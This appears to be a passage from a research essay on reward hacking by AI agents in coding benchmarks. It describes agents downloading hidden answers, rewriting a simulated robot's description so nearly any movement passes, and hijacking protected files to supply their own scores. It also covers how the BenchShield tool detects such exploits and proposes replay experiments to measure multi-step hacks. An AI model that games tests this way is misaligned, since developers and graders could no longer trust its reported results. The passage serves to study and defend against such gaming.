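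Records from the computer that hosts the test can also show that an agent obtained files it should not have seen. On a task about matching customer records, two agents earned full marks. One worked from the records supplied, while the other downloaded the hidden answers from a public copy of the task and converted them into the required format. Graders cannot tell from the submitted answers how an agent obtained them, but they can by checking a record of the download against a list of the grader's private files.

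BenchShield collects this kind of evidence by tracking what the agent could read or change, what reached the grader, and where the score came from. In a test with 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 undecided runs count as errors, its accuracy was 84%. The runs differed from those in the log-only test, and many were replays of known exploits or runs of the official solution, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

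Host records can also attribute tampering to the wrong process. One agent had to write a program that planned movements for a simulated two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass. The agent had finished by then, so even a complete record of file changes would have attributed this one to the grader. BenchShield detected the tampering because a language model had read the submitted program and its earlier drafts. In one draft, the agent had fixed an error that would have stopped the program from finding the robot's description.

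### The number nobody has measured

None of these studies reports what share of hacks need at least two steps. The nearest figure comes from BenchShield's collection of 456 agent runs. Human reviewers examined the runs in detail and found 419 separate exploits in 314 of them. In 110 of these exploits, or 26%, the agent gained access through one weakness and affected the result through another. For example, it might gain control of a protected file and then use that file to supply its own score.

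The true share could be higher or lower than 26%, because one command can exploit two weaknesses and an agent may need several commands to exploit one. The collection also includes exploits that researchers had deliberately encouraged, so its rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Researchers could measure the share directly by replaying hacks. For each confirmed hack, they would restore the environment and repeat only some of the agent's hacking steps. Let $A$ be the set of those steps. The number of steps the hack needs is

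$$K = \min\{\, |S| : S \subseteq A \text{ and the steps in } S \text{ still earn the undeserved reward} \,\}$$

The share of hacks with $K \ge 2$ is still missing. Finding it takes less work than the formula implies, because researchers can test each step alone instead of trying every combination. If any single step is enough, $K$ is 1, and otherwise it is at least 2. The average HackBench log has about eight hacking commands, so it would need about eight replays, each repeated several times if the outcome varied.

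A step should be whatever the training method scores separately. If training scores each command, the Kubernetes trick can be a one-step hack, in which case MONA could not separate its two halves. The trick has two steps if the agent writes the script with one command and runs it with another, but a reviewer who read the script would see the problem immediately.

To measure steering, researchers would therefore also need reviewers to judge each necessary step without knowing what came later. A hack would count as steering only if it needed at least two steps and the reviewers found none of them suspicious. The replays should use hacks from ordinary work, because deliberately encouraged hacks can't show how often steering arises unprompted. Until someone does this, steering could account for almost none or almost all of a 4% cheating rate, and developers can't tell how much cheating MONA would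 prevent in exchange for lower performance.
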